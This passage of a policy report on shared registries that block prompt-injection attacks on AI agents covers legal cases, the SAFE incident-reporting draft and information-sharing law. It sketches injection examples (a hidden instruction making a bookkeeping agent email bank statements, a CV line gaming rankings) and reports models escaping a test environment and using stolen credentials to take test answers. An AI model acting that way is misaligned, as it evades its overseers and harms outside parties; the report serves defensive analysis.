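A match means only that the entry needs a closer look, because attackers also rent space from cloud providers and break into popular sites. Filtering out every match would let those attacks through. MISP's handbook adds that organisations can differ on what counts as a false positive.

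### From addresses to attack text

The findings about voting should apply to attack text, because they result from how people behave and from most reports being true. Rewording an injection would create the same extra work as the rock-phish addresses did. If a registry held a new vote on every version, its volunteers would spend most of their time on copies. They should vote once on the pattern, and a maintainer should then check which texts it matches.

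Overlap between feeds would be even harder to interpret for text than for addresses. Feeds that list the same address have identical entries, but they may store different wordings of the same injection. A comparison would then undercount the overlap unless someone matched the wordings first.

Prompt injection also has no equivalent of a network telescope. Researchers can search public web pages, but not the emails and private documents that agents read. A registry could set up decoy inboxes and count how many of the attacks that arrive there are already on its list. That would give some idea of what share of mass attacks the list covers, but attackers who choose their targets individually would rarely write to a decoy.

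Source entries can cause the same harm as listing shared or reassigned addresses, because many people can publish under one domain and a domain can change owners. Content entries don't go out of date in this way, because a sentence has no owner. BLAG's method of widening entries to neighbouring addresses has no obvious equivalent for text.

BLAG's use of local evidence would be easier to adapt. Before blocking with a new pattern, a deployer could test it on a sample of its own harmless inputs and reject it if it matches too many. The registry could also give every deployer a warning list of common harmless phrases.

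## Zango and Enigma: when a security firm blocks a rival

A deployer that tests an entry on its own traffic may notice that the entry is wrong, but it can't tell from the test whether a competitor of the listed company added it on purpose. American courts have dealt with that possibility in two lawsuits against antivirus companies. In 2009, Kaspersky Lab's American distributor won immunity for blocking Zango's advertising software. Malwarebytes claimed the same immunity for blocking the products of Enigma, a direct competitor, but an appeals court rejected its argument in 2019. The rulings so far concern only whether the lawsuit can go ahead, so nobody has proved that Malwarebytes meant to hurt Enigma.

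### What Section 230(c)(2) protects

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is best known for protecting websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Its paragraph (c)(2) protects those who block things. No "provider or user of an interactive computer service" is liable for:

- (A) "any action voluntarily taken in good faith to restrict access" to material that the provider or user considers "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable"
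- (B) any action taken to give others "the technical means to restrict access" to such material

An internet provider that blocks a website would rely on (A), while a company that supplies filtering software would rely on (B). The words "good faith" appear only in (A). Both depend on what the provider or user considers objectionable, so a mistaken opinion can still be protected.

*Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (Schroeder and Rawlinson, 2019) traces the paragraph to a 1995 ruling in New York. The court held that the online service Prodigy took on greater liability for its users' posts by choosing to filter them, which discouraged companies from developing filters. Lawmakers mainly wanted parents to be able to block pornography, but the phrase "otherwise objectionable" can cover much more.

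### Zango v. Kaspersky

Zango gave people free videos, games and music if they installed its software and let it show them ads as they browsed. Kaspersky Lab's products classified the software as adware and blocked it. According to Zango, a customer who clicked "Allow" on the first warning got a second warning and was still denied access. Zango said McAfee, Norton and Webroot also warned their users but let them ignore the warning.

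The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for nine western states, ruled for Kaspersky in *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc* (Rymer and Fisher, 2009). Judge Pamela Rymer wrote that an antivirus company counts as a provider of an interactive computer service if its customers can download new malware definitions from its servers. Subparagraph (B) therefore protected Kaspersky, whether or not its users could override a block. Unhappy customers could uninstall the product and buy a less restrictive one.

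Zango waited until its final brief to argue that (B) implicitly requires good faith and that its software wasn't objectionable, so the court refused to consider either argument. The ruling settled that antivirus companies can claim the immunity, but left open how far it goes.

Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that, in a later case, a company could use the immunity to block material "for anticompetitive purposes or merely at its malicious whim". His example was a web browser that secretly removes search results favourable to the browser company's competitors. Users can't respond by switching products if they don't know about the block. With an AI agent, a block would be even harder to notice, since the user may see only the finished work and not the tools the agent couldn't use.

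Even the organisations that filed a brief supporting Kaspersky, including McAfee and Sunbelt, argued that the immunity should cover only blocking in good faith.

### How Malwarebytes came to block Enigma

Enigma sold SpyHunter, which removed malware, and RegHunter, a privacy and optimisation program. Malwarebytes had competed with Enigma since 2008, and neither company had flagged the other's products. On 5 October 2016, Malwarebytes changed its criteria for a "potentially unwanted program", or PUP, and its software began to quarantine SpyHunter and RegHunter. Enigma sued two days later.

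Some of the new criteria were fairly specific, such as difficulty in removing a program, but others were much looser, including negative feedback from users and a diminished "user experience". Malwarebytes also reserved the right to list programs that didn't neatly fit any criterion. It considered Enigma's products scareware, software that frightens people into paying by presenting harmless files as dangerous.

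Enigma called this a pretext. It said Malwarebytes was retaliating against it for suing Bleeping Computer, a review site that allegedly earned commissions on Malwarebytes' sales, and for demanding evidence from Malwarebytes for that case.

In December 2016, Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' software. Malwarebytes responded by blocking all of Enigma's web domains as malicious, though it later stopped. Malwarebytes had an obvious security reason to block the installer, because malware also tries to disable antivirus software. Blocking every domain was harder to justify, since it would also have kept customers from pages unrelated to the installer.

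### The 2019 ruling and the dissent

Judge Edward Davila, in the federal trial court in northern California, dismissed the case because he read *Zango* as letting antivirus companies block whatever they considered objectionable. The Ninth Circuit reversed the dismissal, two to one. Judge Mary Schroeder held that "otherwise objectionable" doesn't include software that a provider objects to for anticompetitive reasons. She relied on the goals Congress wrote into Section 230, which include a competitive market and more control for users.

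She also rejected Enigma's argument that the phrase covered only sexual or violent material. Spam, malware and adware could all qualify, so Malwarebytes could still win immunity if its reasons proved legitimate. But at this stage the court had to assume Enigma's account was true.

Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented because she found no exception for competitors in the statute and thought that only Congress could add one. On the wording alone, hers is the stronger argument. Schroeder's best reply is that a company that blocks a product merely because it helps a rival isn't objecting to the material in any sense the list covers. That works when the stated security concern is pure pretext, but the ruling doesn't settle what happens when a company has both a real security concern and a commercial motive.

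Tushnet (2020), in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*, points out that the judges first wrote, more broadly, that blocking couldn't depend on who provided the content, then removed that statement from the opinion. The removal matters for a registry because a source entry bases blocking on who provided the content. If the statement had stayed, a registry might have lost its immunity for listing a known publisher of malicious tools by name.

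Malwarebytes asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges could add to (B) an exception for anticompetitive blocking. The Court declined to hear the case in October 2020, which left the ruling in place without endorsing it. In *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, law professor Goldman criticises Justice Clarence Thomas for using the occasion to attack Section 230 more generally. Goldman had helped file a brief supporting Malwarebytes' request.

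### When the blocked company isn't a rival

PC Drivers Headquarters, which sold software that updates computer drivers, also sued Malwarebytes over the PUP label. Davila dismissed its complaint in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2019), before the *Enigma* appeal was decided. The company, by then called Asurvio, tried again after *Enigma*. In March 2020, Davila again found Malwarebytes immune, this time because the two companies were not direct competitors.

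The same label could therefore be protected when applied to one company but not when applied to another. This distinction may be hard to apply to AI agents, because a company that sells a complete agent, with its own browser, memory and security filter, competes to some extent with the makers of all three kinds of tool.

### Can "malicious" be false?

After Malwarebytes lost its immunity, Enigma still needed a valid legal claim. Its main claim was false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law that covers false statements of fact but not opinions. Davila dismissed the case again, this time because he considered all of Malwarebytes' labels opinions.

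The Ninth Circuit partly disagreed in *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc* (Clifton, Baker and Bumatay, 2023). Judge Richard Clifton reasoned that customers expect a security company to identify malware, and that experts can check whether a program is malware. "Malicious" and "threat" could therefore be statements of fact, while "potentially unwanted program" was too vague to be one. He compared the labels with those in an earlier case about a guide to nutritional supplements, where the guide's star ratings were opinions but its medal for meeting two measurable standards was a factual claim.

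| Wording | Fact or opinion? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| "Potentially unwanted program" | Too vague to be a statement of fact | Holding in *Enigma*, 2023 |
| "Malicious" or "threat", used by a security company about a rival's software | Can be a statement of fact | Holding in *Enigma*, 2023 |
| A star rating based on the reviewer's own criteria | Opinion | Holding in the supplements case |
| "This tool sends users' keys to an outside server" | Probably a statement of fact | Inference |

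Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented, noting that a US government glossary had at least 20 definitions of "threat" and that Malwarebytes' own guide said some threats weren't malicious. He also pointed out that Malwarebytes had called only Enigma's websites malicious, not its programs. He feared that security companies would hesitate to flag software if a court might later disagree with the classification.

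These are good reasons to doubt that the labels had one fixed meaning, but Enigma still has to prove that the labels were false and misled customers. As with email blocklists, a registry can avoid much of this argument by stating what a tool did and keeping the evidence. The label "potentially unwanted" carries less legal risk, but a deployer can't tell from it whether the tool steals passwords or is only annoying.

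### Where the Enigma case stands

Malwarebytes next argued that labels inside its own product weren't advertising. Davila rejected this argument on 6 June 2024 in the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Renewed Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint*. According to Enigma, the labels appeared in free versions of Malwarebytes' software, sometimes near an "Upgrade Now" button. Enigma also reported hundreds of customer complaints, some from people who thought Enigma's products were malware.

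Goldman strongly criticises this decision in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, but he acknowledges that free trials sell more upgrades when they find more threats, and that a vendor could in theory gain even more by flagging its competitors.

Three claims survived: false advertising, deceptive business practices under New York law, and interference with business relations. The Ninth Circuit had already rejected a claim of interference with contracts, because customers who cancelled their subscriptions hadn't broken a contract. Davila gave Malwarebytes 14 days to answer the remaining claims. Establishing that Enigma could sue had taken nearly eight years. No trial, settlement or later ruling appears to have been reported.

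### Should a security firm have immunity?

That delay is a good argument for immunity. A company that correctly blocks a harmful program could spend years in court if the program's maker also sells a competing product and alleges a bad motive. In *Terrible Ninth Circuit 230(c)(2) Ruling Will Make the Internet More Dangerous*, Goldman predicted that the 2019 decision would paralyse security vendors' decision-making. The suits against Malwarebytes show that the legal risk is real, but not how often it has led vendors to leave harmful software alone.

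Makers of unwanted software have an incentive to sue or threaten to sue. In its piece *Zango v. Kaspersky*, Sunbelt welcomed the 2009 ruling as legal cover for antivirus companies. Sunbelt sold antivirus software itself, and an adware vendor had recently complained that Sunbelt's policies made antivirus companies a law unto themselves.

The argument against immunity is that a security label can stop a rival's sale at the moment of installation. The customer usually can't check the warning and has a good reason to obey it. The rival can't easily persuade people to ignore the warning, because a criminal would also tell them to ignore it.

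A shared registry makes abuse more damaging. Rymer expected dissatisfied customers to switch to another antivirus product, but if most agent products use the same registry, customers can't avoid a false entry by switching products. Limiting immunity to good-faith blocking, as Kaspersky's supporters proposed, seems a fair compromise, though it would still leave honest defenders with legal costs because courts can rarely judge a company's motives without examining evidence.

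### A vote to list a competitor's tool

Suppose a vendor sells a browser tool for AI agents and has one of five votes on a registry's committee. A rival's browser tool sends each page to the rival's server for processing. The vendor reports this as data theft and votes with two other members to list the tool as "malicious". Deployers' agents then block it. The rival says its customers had agreed to the processing and sues in federal court in California.

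No court has applied Section 230(c)(2) to AI agents. But courts have treated software as material that a company can block, which suggests that the immunity probably also covers blocking an agent's tools.

The vendor that reports a rival is in the weakest position. Under the 2019 holding, a company has no immunity if it blocks a direct competitor for anticompetitive reasons. Extending that holding to a report or a vote is an inference, but it would make little sense if a vendor could regain its immunity by acting through a committee. The rival would still have to prove its claims. A report that only the committee reads is probably not advertising, because advertising has to reach potential buyers. But if the vendor repeats the word "malicious" on its own sales page, the word could count as a false statement of fact under the 2023 holding.

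*Zango* protects companies that supply filtering software and update it from their servers. A registry that provides both a feed and the software to enforce it closely resembles Kaspersky, but one that publishes only a list has a less certain claim to that protection. No court has decided whether one committee member's motive counts as the registry's own. The registry could argue much more convincingly that it acted for security reasons if independent maintainers examined the tool's traffic and the vendor didn't vote.

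Another part of Section 230, (c)(1), may protect the registry if it only passes on the vendor's words, but not if it chooses the word "malicious" itself. The registry would also have a good defence against a false advertising claim if it sells nothing. In the 2024 order, Davila distinguished Malwarebytes from neutral databases, such as one that gives insurers information about medicines. He did so to explain why earlier cases didn't help Malwarebytes, so the comparison is useful but isn't a holding about registries. A registry that promotes its members' products next to its warnings would look more like Malwarebytes.

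A deployer that blocks the rival's tool on its own agents probably faces little legal risk, though this is entirely inference. Section 230(c)(2) protects users as well as providers, and a deployer with no interest in the rival's failure can usually show good faith. The rival would also struggle to find a valid claim, because companies are generally free not to use a product. The risk grows if the deployer sells a competing tool or tells its own customers that the rival's tool is malicious.

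The Ninth Circuit's holdings bind only the federal courts in its region, and Davila's orders don't bind other judges. New York's state courts can reject the Ninth Circuit's reading of New York law. A registry also can't count on being sued in California. Enigma first sued in New York, and in 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that Malwarebytes could be sued there because it sold software to New Yorkers through its website.

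## The SAFE proposal and the US law on sharing threat information

Section 230 can protect a company that blocks a suspicious tool, and another American law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies that tell each other about threats. The 2015 act matters to the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a plan by more than 120 organisations to pool what they learn from incidents involving AI agents, because SAFE itself would give its members no legal protection. In early December 2026, SAFE was apparently still a draft, and the act was days from expiring.

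### Where SAFE came from

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their models had attacked outside companies during tests. OpenAI's models escaped a closed test environment and used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take test answers from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic's models attacked real targets because a configuration error had left the tests connected to the internet.

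SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the chipmaker NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July, between the two announcements. The alliance started with about two dozen members and passed 120 within eight days.

The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, published the SAFE draft on 4 August and invited public comment. Its *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) lists Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat among the drafters. The drafters include one of the victims, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

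### What members would report, and when

SAFE members would report what an agent did, whether or not anyone had attacked it. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, they would report an agent that gets into somebody else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live system after its operator suspects that it shouldn't. Members would also report some near misses. The draft makes no exception for an agent that believed it was in a simulation.

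A prompt injection would therefore come to SAFE's attention mainly through its consequences. Suppose a bookkeeping firm's agent reads a hidden instruction on the site that offers free invoice templates, and emails a client's bank statements to a stranger. The firm discovers this on Wednesday 3 March 2027. If every deadline runs from that day, the firm has this timetable:

| Deadline | What the firm does | Date |
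|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells affected organisations | 3 March |
| 72 hours | Tells customers whose data it may have exposed | 6 March |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential report | 9 March |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary report of the facts | 2 April |
| 90 days | Reports on what it has fixed | 1 June |

The 30-day deadline is flexible. Cybersecurity Dive quotes the draft's qualification that publication is "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints".

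These deadlines are too long for a blocklist. Other deployers' agents could visit the page for six days before a report to SAFE was due, and the deadlines don't include the time SAFE would need to turn the report into a rule. A MoltThreats subscriber normally gets a new entry within about two days of its publication. SAFE's timetable would help more against a template that attackers reuse for months.

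But the evidence would be much better than what MoltThreats requires. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* reports that members could have to keep the agent's prompts, tool calls, logs, permissions and approvals, and a full timeline. With those records, a maintainer could confirm that the agent read the hidden instruction and then sent the bank statements. The shop owner who invents an attack by a competitor would have to forge all of these records and make them consistent.

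### Would SAFE become a registry?

The Linux Foundation says only that SAFE "could publish" detection rules, "where appropriate". It lists them with reusable tests, machine-readable policies, recommended configurations and advice on responding to incidents. A detection rule that names a domain or a text pattern would be an entry as defined here, and a machine-readable policy could block that domain or pattern automatically.

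No such rule would help with many incidents, because failures by agents often leave "no signature to match", as Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). That is true of the two incidents behind SAFE, in which the models chose their own targets and no outsider had written any text for them to find. It is less true of the bookkeeping firm's case, because the site's address and the hidden instruction could both become blocklist entries.

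Campus Technology lists some of the draft's possible recommendations for agents that reach real systems by accident. For example, an agent could be unable to contact any address outside an approved list, or could stop automatically when it is unclear what it may do. An approved list would have kept the bank statements from the stranger even if the attacker had used completely new wording, but it would also have stopped the agent from emailing a new client until somebody added the address. These controls don't depend on the attack already being in a registry, so SAFE may turn out to be more useful for advice than for blocklist entries.

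### Who would control the findings?

The Linux Foundation promises that SAFE will have independent governance and that no single vendor or "industry segment" will control its findings. Its announcement contains no rules for keeping that promise. It doesn't specify who would appoint analysts, vote on detection rules, pay for the work or break ties, or whether members would have to abstain when a rule concerned a competitor. *Flight recorders without immunity*, a critique of the draft by TinyFish, which makes AI web agents, lists a governance structure among the things SAFE lacks.

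The missing rules could determine whether the promise has any effect. If the drafting companies held five of nine seats on a committee, no single vendor could pass a rule alone, but the five could pass any rule together. Whether the five count as one industry segment depends on who defines the segments. NVIDIA makes chips, Cisco makes network equipment and Hugging Face hosts models, so they could say they belong to three different segments. But all five drafters also supply software that deployers use to build, run or protect agents, and a small company selling a competing product might see them as one segment.

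Such a committee could favour its members without listing a rival's product. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes OpenShell, the company's own software for restricting what an agent can see and do, and Cisco's DefenseClaw, which runs on top of it. If SAFE recommended a configuration closely resembling OpenShell, NVIDIA would benefit even if the advice was sound. Both products are open, which makes it easier for competitors to offer something compatible.

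NVIDIA, which started the alliance, gave up control of it on 2 September 2026, when the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation. This is an improvement, but companies can still vote in their own interests under a neutral host. Membership fees fund many Linux Foundation projects, and the highest-paying members often get seats on the board that controls the budget. A separate technical committee usually makes the technical decisions. If the alliance adopts this model, it will matter a great deal which body approves detection rules.

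Axios reports that government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers", so an official who wanted a website blocked would have no vote.

### Reporting without a safe harbour

NVIDIA compares SAFE to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which American pilots report mistakes and near misses. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026) explains that pilots use it because their reports go to NASA, which can't fine them and removes their names before anyone else sees the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which can fine them, also waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. The system has received more than a million reports.

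SAFE members would report to the alliance, which includes many of their competitors and suppliers. The draft proposes removing identifying details but offers no protection from lawsuits or fines. If the bookkeeping firm's client sued, the client's lawyers could demand the logs that the firm had preserved for SAFE. TinyFish expects companies to stay silent for this reason.

Julien Soriano, a security executive at NVIDIA, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That may be true of attacks they have stopped, but a company that has just leaked a client's bank statements has much more to lose by sharing. Joining an alliance is less risky than admitting such a leak.

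SAFE doesn't seem to have tested this yet. The Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments in September. The Linux Foundation (2026) opened its November newsletter with news of several other AI agent projects and didn't mention SAFE there. That is weak evidence of a delay, but there appears to be no public record of an adopted version, a member report or a detection rule.

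### Two clubs with different members

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing from the alliance at its launch (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*; Cawley, 2026, *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*). None had joined when the SAFE draft appeared a week later. OpenAI and Anthropic were still absent in September, according to The Stack's *nvidia moves open security alliance to linux foundation*, and no later report suggests that any of the three has joined.

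Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave as a reason his worry that people would use open-weight models as weapons. The alliance promotes these models, which anyone can download and run, so the dispute is about more than SAFE. The three companies do work with the Linux Foundation elsewhere. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* lists all of them as backers of Akrites, a project for fixing flaws in open-source software.

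In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Sybil attacks pose little threat to such a small group. The shop owner can't open thirty accounts, and a member that sent a false report would have to explain it to five companies that know who sent it. But the freelancer whose agent sorts email can't join either, so the freelancer can't report an attack directly and learns of one only if a member builds the warning into a product. The owner of a wrongly accused website may never find out that the members discussed the site.

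The alliance accepts applications from companies, researchers and governments, so SAFE could receive reports from many more victims. It would also need checks on false reports, which a group of six can mostly do without. Microsoft and Amazon belong to both groups; Amazon joined the alliance in August. Either company could pass warnings between the groups, but only if the Forum's confidentiality terms allow it.

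### What the 2015 act lets companies share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lets companies share two kinds of information with each other or with the federal government. Sharing is voluntary and must be for a cybersecurity purpose, which means protecting a computer system or its data.

A "cyber threat indicator" is information necessary to describe or identify a threat. The act's examples include a method of getting past a security control, a weakness in software, and a trick that makes a legitimate user unwittingly help an attacker. A "defensive measure" is something that detects, prevents or reduces a known or suspected threat. The definition specifically includes signatures but excludes measures that seriously harm other people's systems, so a qualifying rule could block a malicious server but not knock it offline.

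Before sharing an indicator, a company must check it for personal information that isn't directly related to the threat and remove any it knows is there. It can use software for this. If the bookkeeping firm shared the hidden instruction and the agent's email, it would have to delete the client's name and account number. It could keep the stranger's email address, even if that identified a person, because the address is part of the attack.

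If a company follows these rules, courts must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against it for sharing or receiving the information. Companies that receive an indicator must also follow any lawful restrictions the sender places on its use. A registry could use this requirement to stop subscribers from republishing an entry that would help attackers.

The act would cover only part of what SAFE asks for, because a full record of what the agent did that day contains much that isn't necessary to identify the threat. The act also protects the firm only from liability for sharing the information, so the client could still sue it for losing the bank statements. If the firm shares an indicator with the federal government, it keeps any legal privilege that keeps the information out of court. The act doesn't extend that protection to reports to a private body like SAFE.

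### Does a prompt injection count as a threat?

Congress wrote the act before AI agents of this kind existed, and no court appears to have applied it to prompt injection, but its wording is broad enough to cover the clear cases. The act defines a "cybersecurity threat" as an action on or through an information system that may lead to an unauthorised attempt to harm the security of a system or its data. Planting an instruction that makes an agent send out bank statements fits this definition.

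The instruction should also count as an indicator because it arguably exploits a weakness in software, namely the model's inability to keep instructions and data apart. The act defines a weakness as any attribute of software, hardware or procedure that could help someone defeat a security control, so this one counts even though it has no patch. It is harder to argue that the instruction tricks a legitimate user, since it is doubtful whether an agent is a "user".

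Other injections are harder to classify. For example, a job applicant might hide a sentence in a CV telling the employer's agent to rank that CV first. The sentence may corrupt the search results, which would affect the integrity of the employer's data, but the applicant hasn't broken into any system, so a court could decide either way.

The act clearly excludes actions that the First Amendment protects and actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service. Khodayari and colleagues found many injections in which site owners were only defending their own material. A site owner's request not to copy an article is probably lawful speech, so a registry that listed it as an attack shouldn't expect the act's protection. Sorting reports by purpose before sharing them would help the registry avoid this problem and spare its users many pointless blocks.

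### When the shared entry is wrong

The act has no explicit test of accuracy, and its definition of a defensive measure includes suspected threats. This suggests the following results:

| What happens | Does the act protect it? |
|---|---|
| A deployer reports a harmless page after an honest mistake | Probably |
| A registry passes on that report, believing it | Probably |
| The shop owner invents an attack to hurt a competitor | Probably not, because the purpose isn't security |
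| A vendor repeats the accusation in its advertising | Probably not, for the same reason |
| A deployer blocks the page | No |

The first two answers are open to dispute. An indicator is information that identifies a threat, and the owner of the harmless page could argue that there was no threat to identify. A registry would have a stronger case if it shared the entry as a detection rule for a suspected attack, because the act's definition of such rules mentions suspected threats.

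Some cases would also take a long time to resolve. If the owner claims that the reporter acted out of malice, the court may have to examine the reporter's motives before it can decide whether the act applies. Enigma and Malwarebytes spent years litigating preliminary questions of this kind under a different law.

The last row may surprise deployers, because the act permits a company to use defensive measures on its own systems but bans lawsuits only over monitoring, sharing and receiving. A company that blocks something has to rely on Section 230 for protection. One bad entry could therefore fall under two laws, because the registry would rely on the 2015 act when it sends the entry and the deployer would rely on Section 230 when it enforces it.

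### Sharing is exempt, boycotts are not

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and competitors who share a registry exchange information and may decide together what to block. Under the 2015 act, companies don't violate antitrust law by giving each other indicators, defensive measures or help with a threat. But the act doesn't permit them to fix prices, divide up or monopolise a market, organise a boycott, or swap customer lists or plans for future products.

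Suppose three vendors of browser tools tell each other that a fourth vendor's tool leaks users' keys, and attach the logs. The exemption should cover that. If they also agree that none of their products will work with the fourth tool until its maker leaves the market, they have organised a boycott. Most disputes would fall between these two cases, so a registry has a good reason to let each deployer decide whether to block. Requiring all members to enforce every entry would look much more like a boycott.

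SAFE's voting rules also matter, because a vendor could pack a meeting with recruits if every member could vote on detection rules. American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, did this in the 1980s to keep out competition from plastic. A private association was about to vote on whether to allow plastic conduit in its model electrical code, which many states and cities adopted as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* that the largest steel conduit maker was not immune from an antitrust suit over the vote, even though the steel companies had broken none of the association's rules.

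Ordinary sharing carries little antitrust risk even without the exemption. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, said that exchanging technical information about threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns because it differs from exchanging prices or business plans. But their policy doesn't stop a private company from suing.

### A law that keeps expiring

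The 2015 act was meant to last ten years. It first lapsed on 1 October 2025, during a government shutdown, for about six weeks. It lapsed again in early 2026. Congress then renewed it until the end of September, and another short extension moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

Hardly anyone in the debate seems to want the protections to end. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress in November to extend the protections through 2035. They wanted the renewal attached to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. But Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, described a standoff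 that had already lasted more than a year.

Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the act, is holding up a long renewal by insisting that it include a provision on speech. Paul has long accused the federal cybersecurity agency of helping to censor Americans online. The act already excludes protected speech from its definition of a threat, but that exclusion doesn't address what the agency does under its other powers.

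Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (23 November 2026) still gave the law's expiry date as 11 December, and no further renewal appears to have been reported by 5 December.

If the act lapses again, it will continue to protect information that companies shared while it was in force. An entry sent by a registry on 10 December would stay protected, but the same entry sent on 12 December would not be unless Congress later covered the gap. This is one more reason for a registry to date every entry and revision. A registry can keep operating during a lapse because the act was never the only legal basis for sharing, but cautious members may hold back their reports. *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, who considers short renewals counterproductive.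 A company would have trouble justifying years of investment in a sharing system if its lawyers had to review the legal position every few months.

### Sharing in the European Union

European law encourages sharing but gives weaker protection than the US law does. The NIS2 directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, requires member states to let organisations voluntarily exchange information about threats, near misses and weaknesses. DORA, a separate regulation, lets banks and other financial firms do the same within trusted groups if they follow data protection and competition rules.

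Neither law bans lawsuits or grants an antitrust exemption as the American act does. European data protection law is also stricter. An American company has to remove only unrelated personal information that it knows about, while a European company needs a legal basis for sharing any personal data, including the attacker's email address. Protecting a network can provide that basis, but the company must share only the data necessary for that purpose. A registry with members in both places could apply the European standard to every entry, or withhold some entries from its European members and leave their agents exposed to those attacks.

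## What the cases share, applied to one registry for AI agents

The early registries for AI agents and the older lists differ in who can report an attack, who decides and who pays:

| Case | Who may report | Evidence needed | Who decides | Removal | Who pays | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoltThreats | Registered agents, with their users' approval | Description and indicators | PromptIntel's maintainers | Expiry or revocation | Not stated | Broad rules; withdrawals can take two days |
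| prompt-shield feed | The maintainer, mostly from public sources | A known attack text | One maintainer | New version of the feed | Not stated | Everything depends on one person and one key |
| SAFE (draft) | Members | Logs and a timeline | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Apparently not adopted yet |
| Spamhaus | Its own team and automated systems | Signs of spam or of support for spammers | Its own team | Free, on request | Partly subscribers | Lawsuits; secret criteria |
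| ORBS | Its operator | A relay test, or the refusal of one | Its operator | Operator's choice | Its operator | Listed servers it hadn't tested |
| UCEPROTECT | Its own spam traps | Mail sent to a trap | Automatic thresholds | Free after a week, or for a fee | Partly the owners of listed addresses | Blocked whole networks |
| Osirusoft | Not known | Not known | Its operator | Appeals failed during an attack | Its operator | Listed every address |
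| VirusTotal | Anyone | A file or web address | Each antivirus company | Each company corrects its own verdict | Partly paying customers | Copied verdicts; doctored files |
| PhishTank | Anyone | A site that voters can visit | Registered users | Reversal after a dispute | Not stated | Slow; 25 people cast most votes |
| Malwarebytes | Its own staff | Its own criteria | Malwarebytes | Its own decision | Its customers | Blocked a competitor; years in court |

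In many of these cases something bad had happened, but the blocklist entry covered more than the evidence supported, and that caused the damage. UCEPROTECT's traps had received spam, and the doctored printer file did contain malicious code. Checking whether reports were true would therefore have prevented only part of the harm.

Operators and subscribers also counted copies of one judgement as separate judgements, as when antivirus companies copied Kaspersky Lab's false detections. Wrong entries usually hurt outsiders, who had no vote and often no quick way to appeal, so the operator had little reason to correct the errors quickly.

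SAFE might include more of the people affected. Axios reports that SAFE's draft invites independent researchers and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI developers and deployers. But the owner of a wrongly listed website would still be an outsider.

### What is different about agents

The text of an attack can vary freely. *HiveFence* (Kim, 2026) promises that its defence network for agents shares only a SHA-256 hash of each attack. Changing a single character changes the hash completely, so it can catch only exact copies. Looser patterns catch more, but prompt-shield's patterns still missed most of the subtler injections.

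Agents can also report attacks and enforce entries without human involvement. HiveFence's sample code reports a new pattern automatically, a "community" votes on it, and every connected agent receives the approved version. Kim claims this voting produces zero false positives but gives no test results. According to the security scan on ClawHub's *HiveFence* page, the skill declares no credentials for reporting or voting. Snyk's *prompt-guard* (2026), an audit of a related skill that downloads HiveFence's patterns, warns that untrusted submissions could change what an agent blocks or allows. If agents cast the votes too, the same faulty detector could report a harmless text, confirm the report and cause every connected agent to block it.

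The third difference is that a wrong block can stop a task midway. When a mail server refuses a message, the sender usually gets an error notice and can try again. PromptIntel tells an agent to stop immediately and use no more tools when it encounters a blocking entry. If the agent has cancelled a customer's old flight but not yet booked the new one, the customer is left without a flight.

A wrong block therefore does more harm after the cancellation than before it, so the agent should need stronger evidence to block later in the task. Ideally, the agent would check all the tools and sites a task needs before the first step it can't undo.

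The PyPI page for *prompt-shield* describes a mode that removes the suspicious passage from a tool's output and lets the agent continue. This avoids the half-finished booking, but if the mode removes a harmless sentence from a contract, the agent could make a different mistake.

### Three reports, or one report three times

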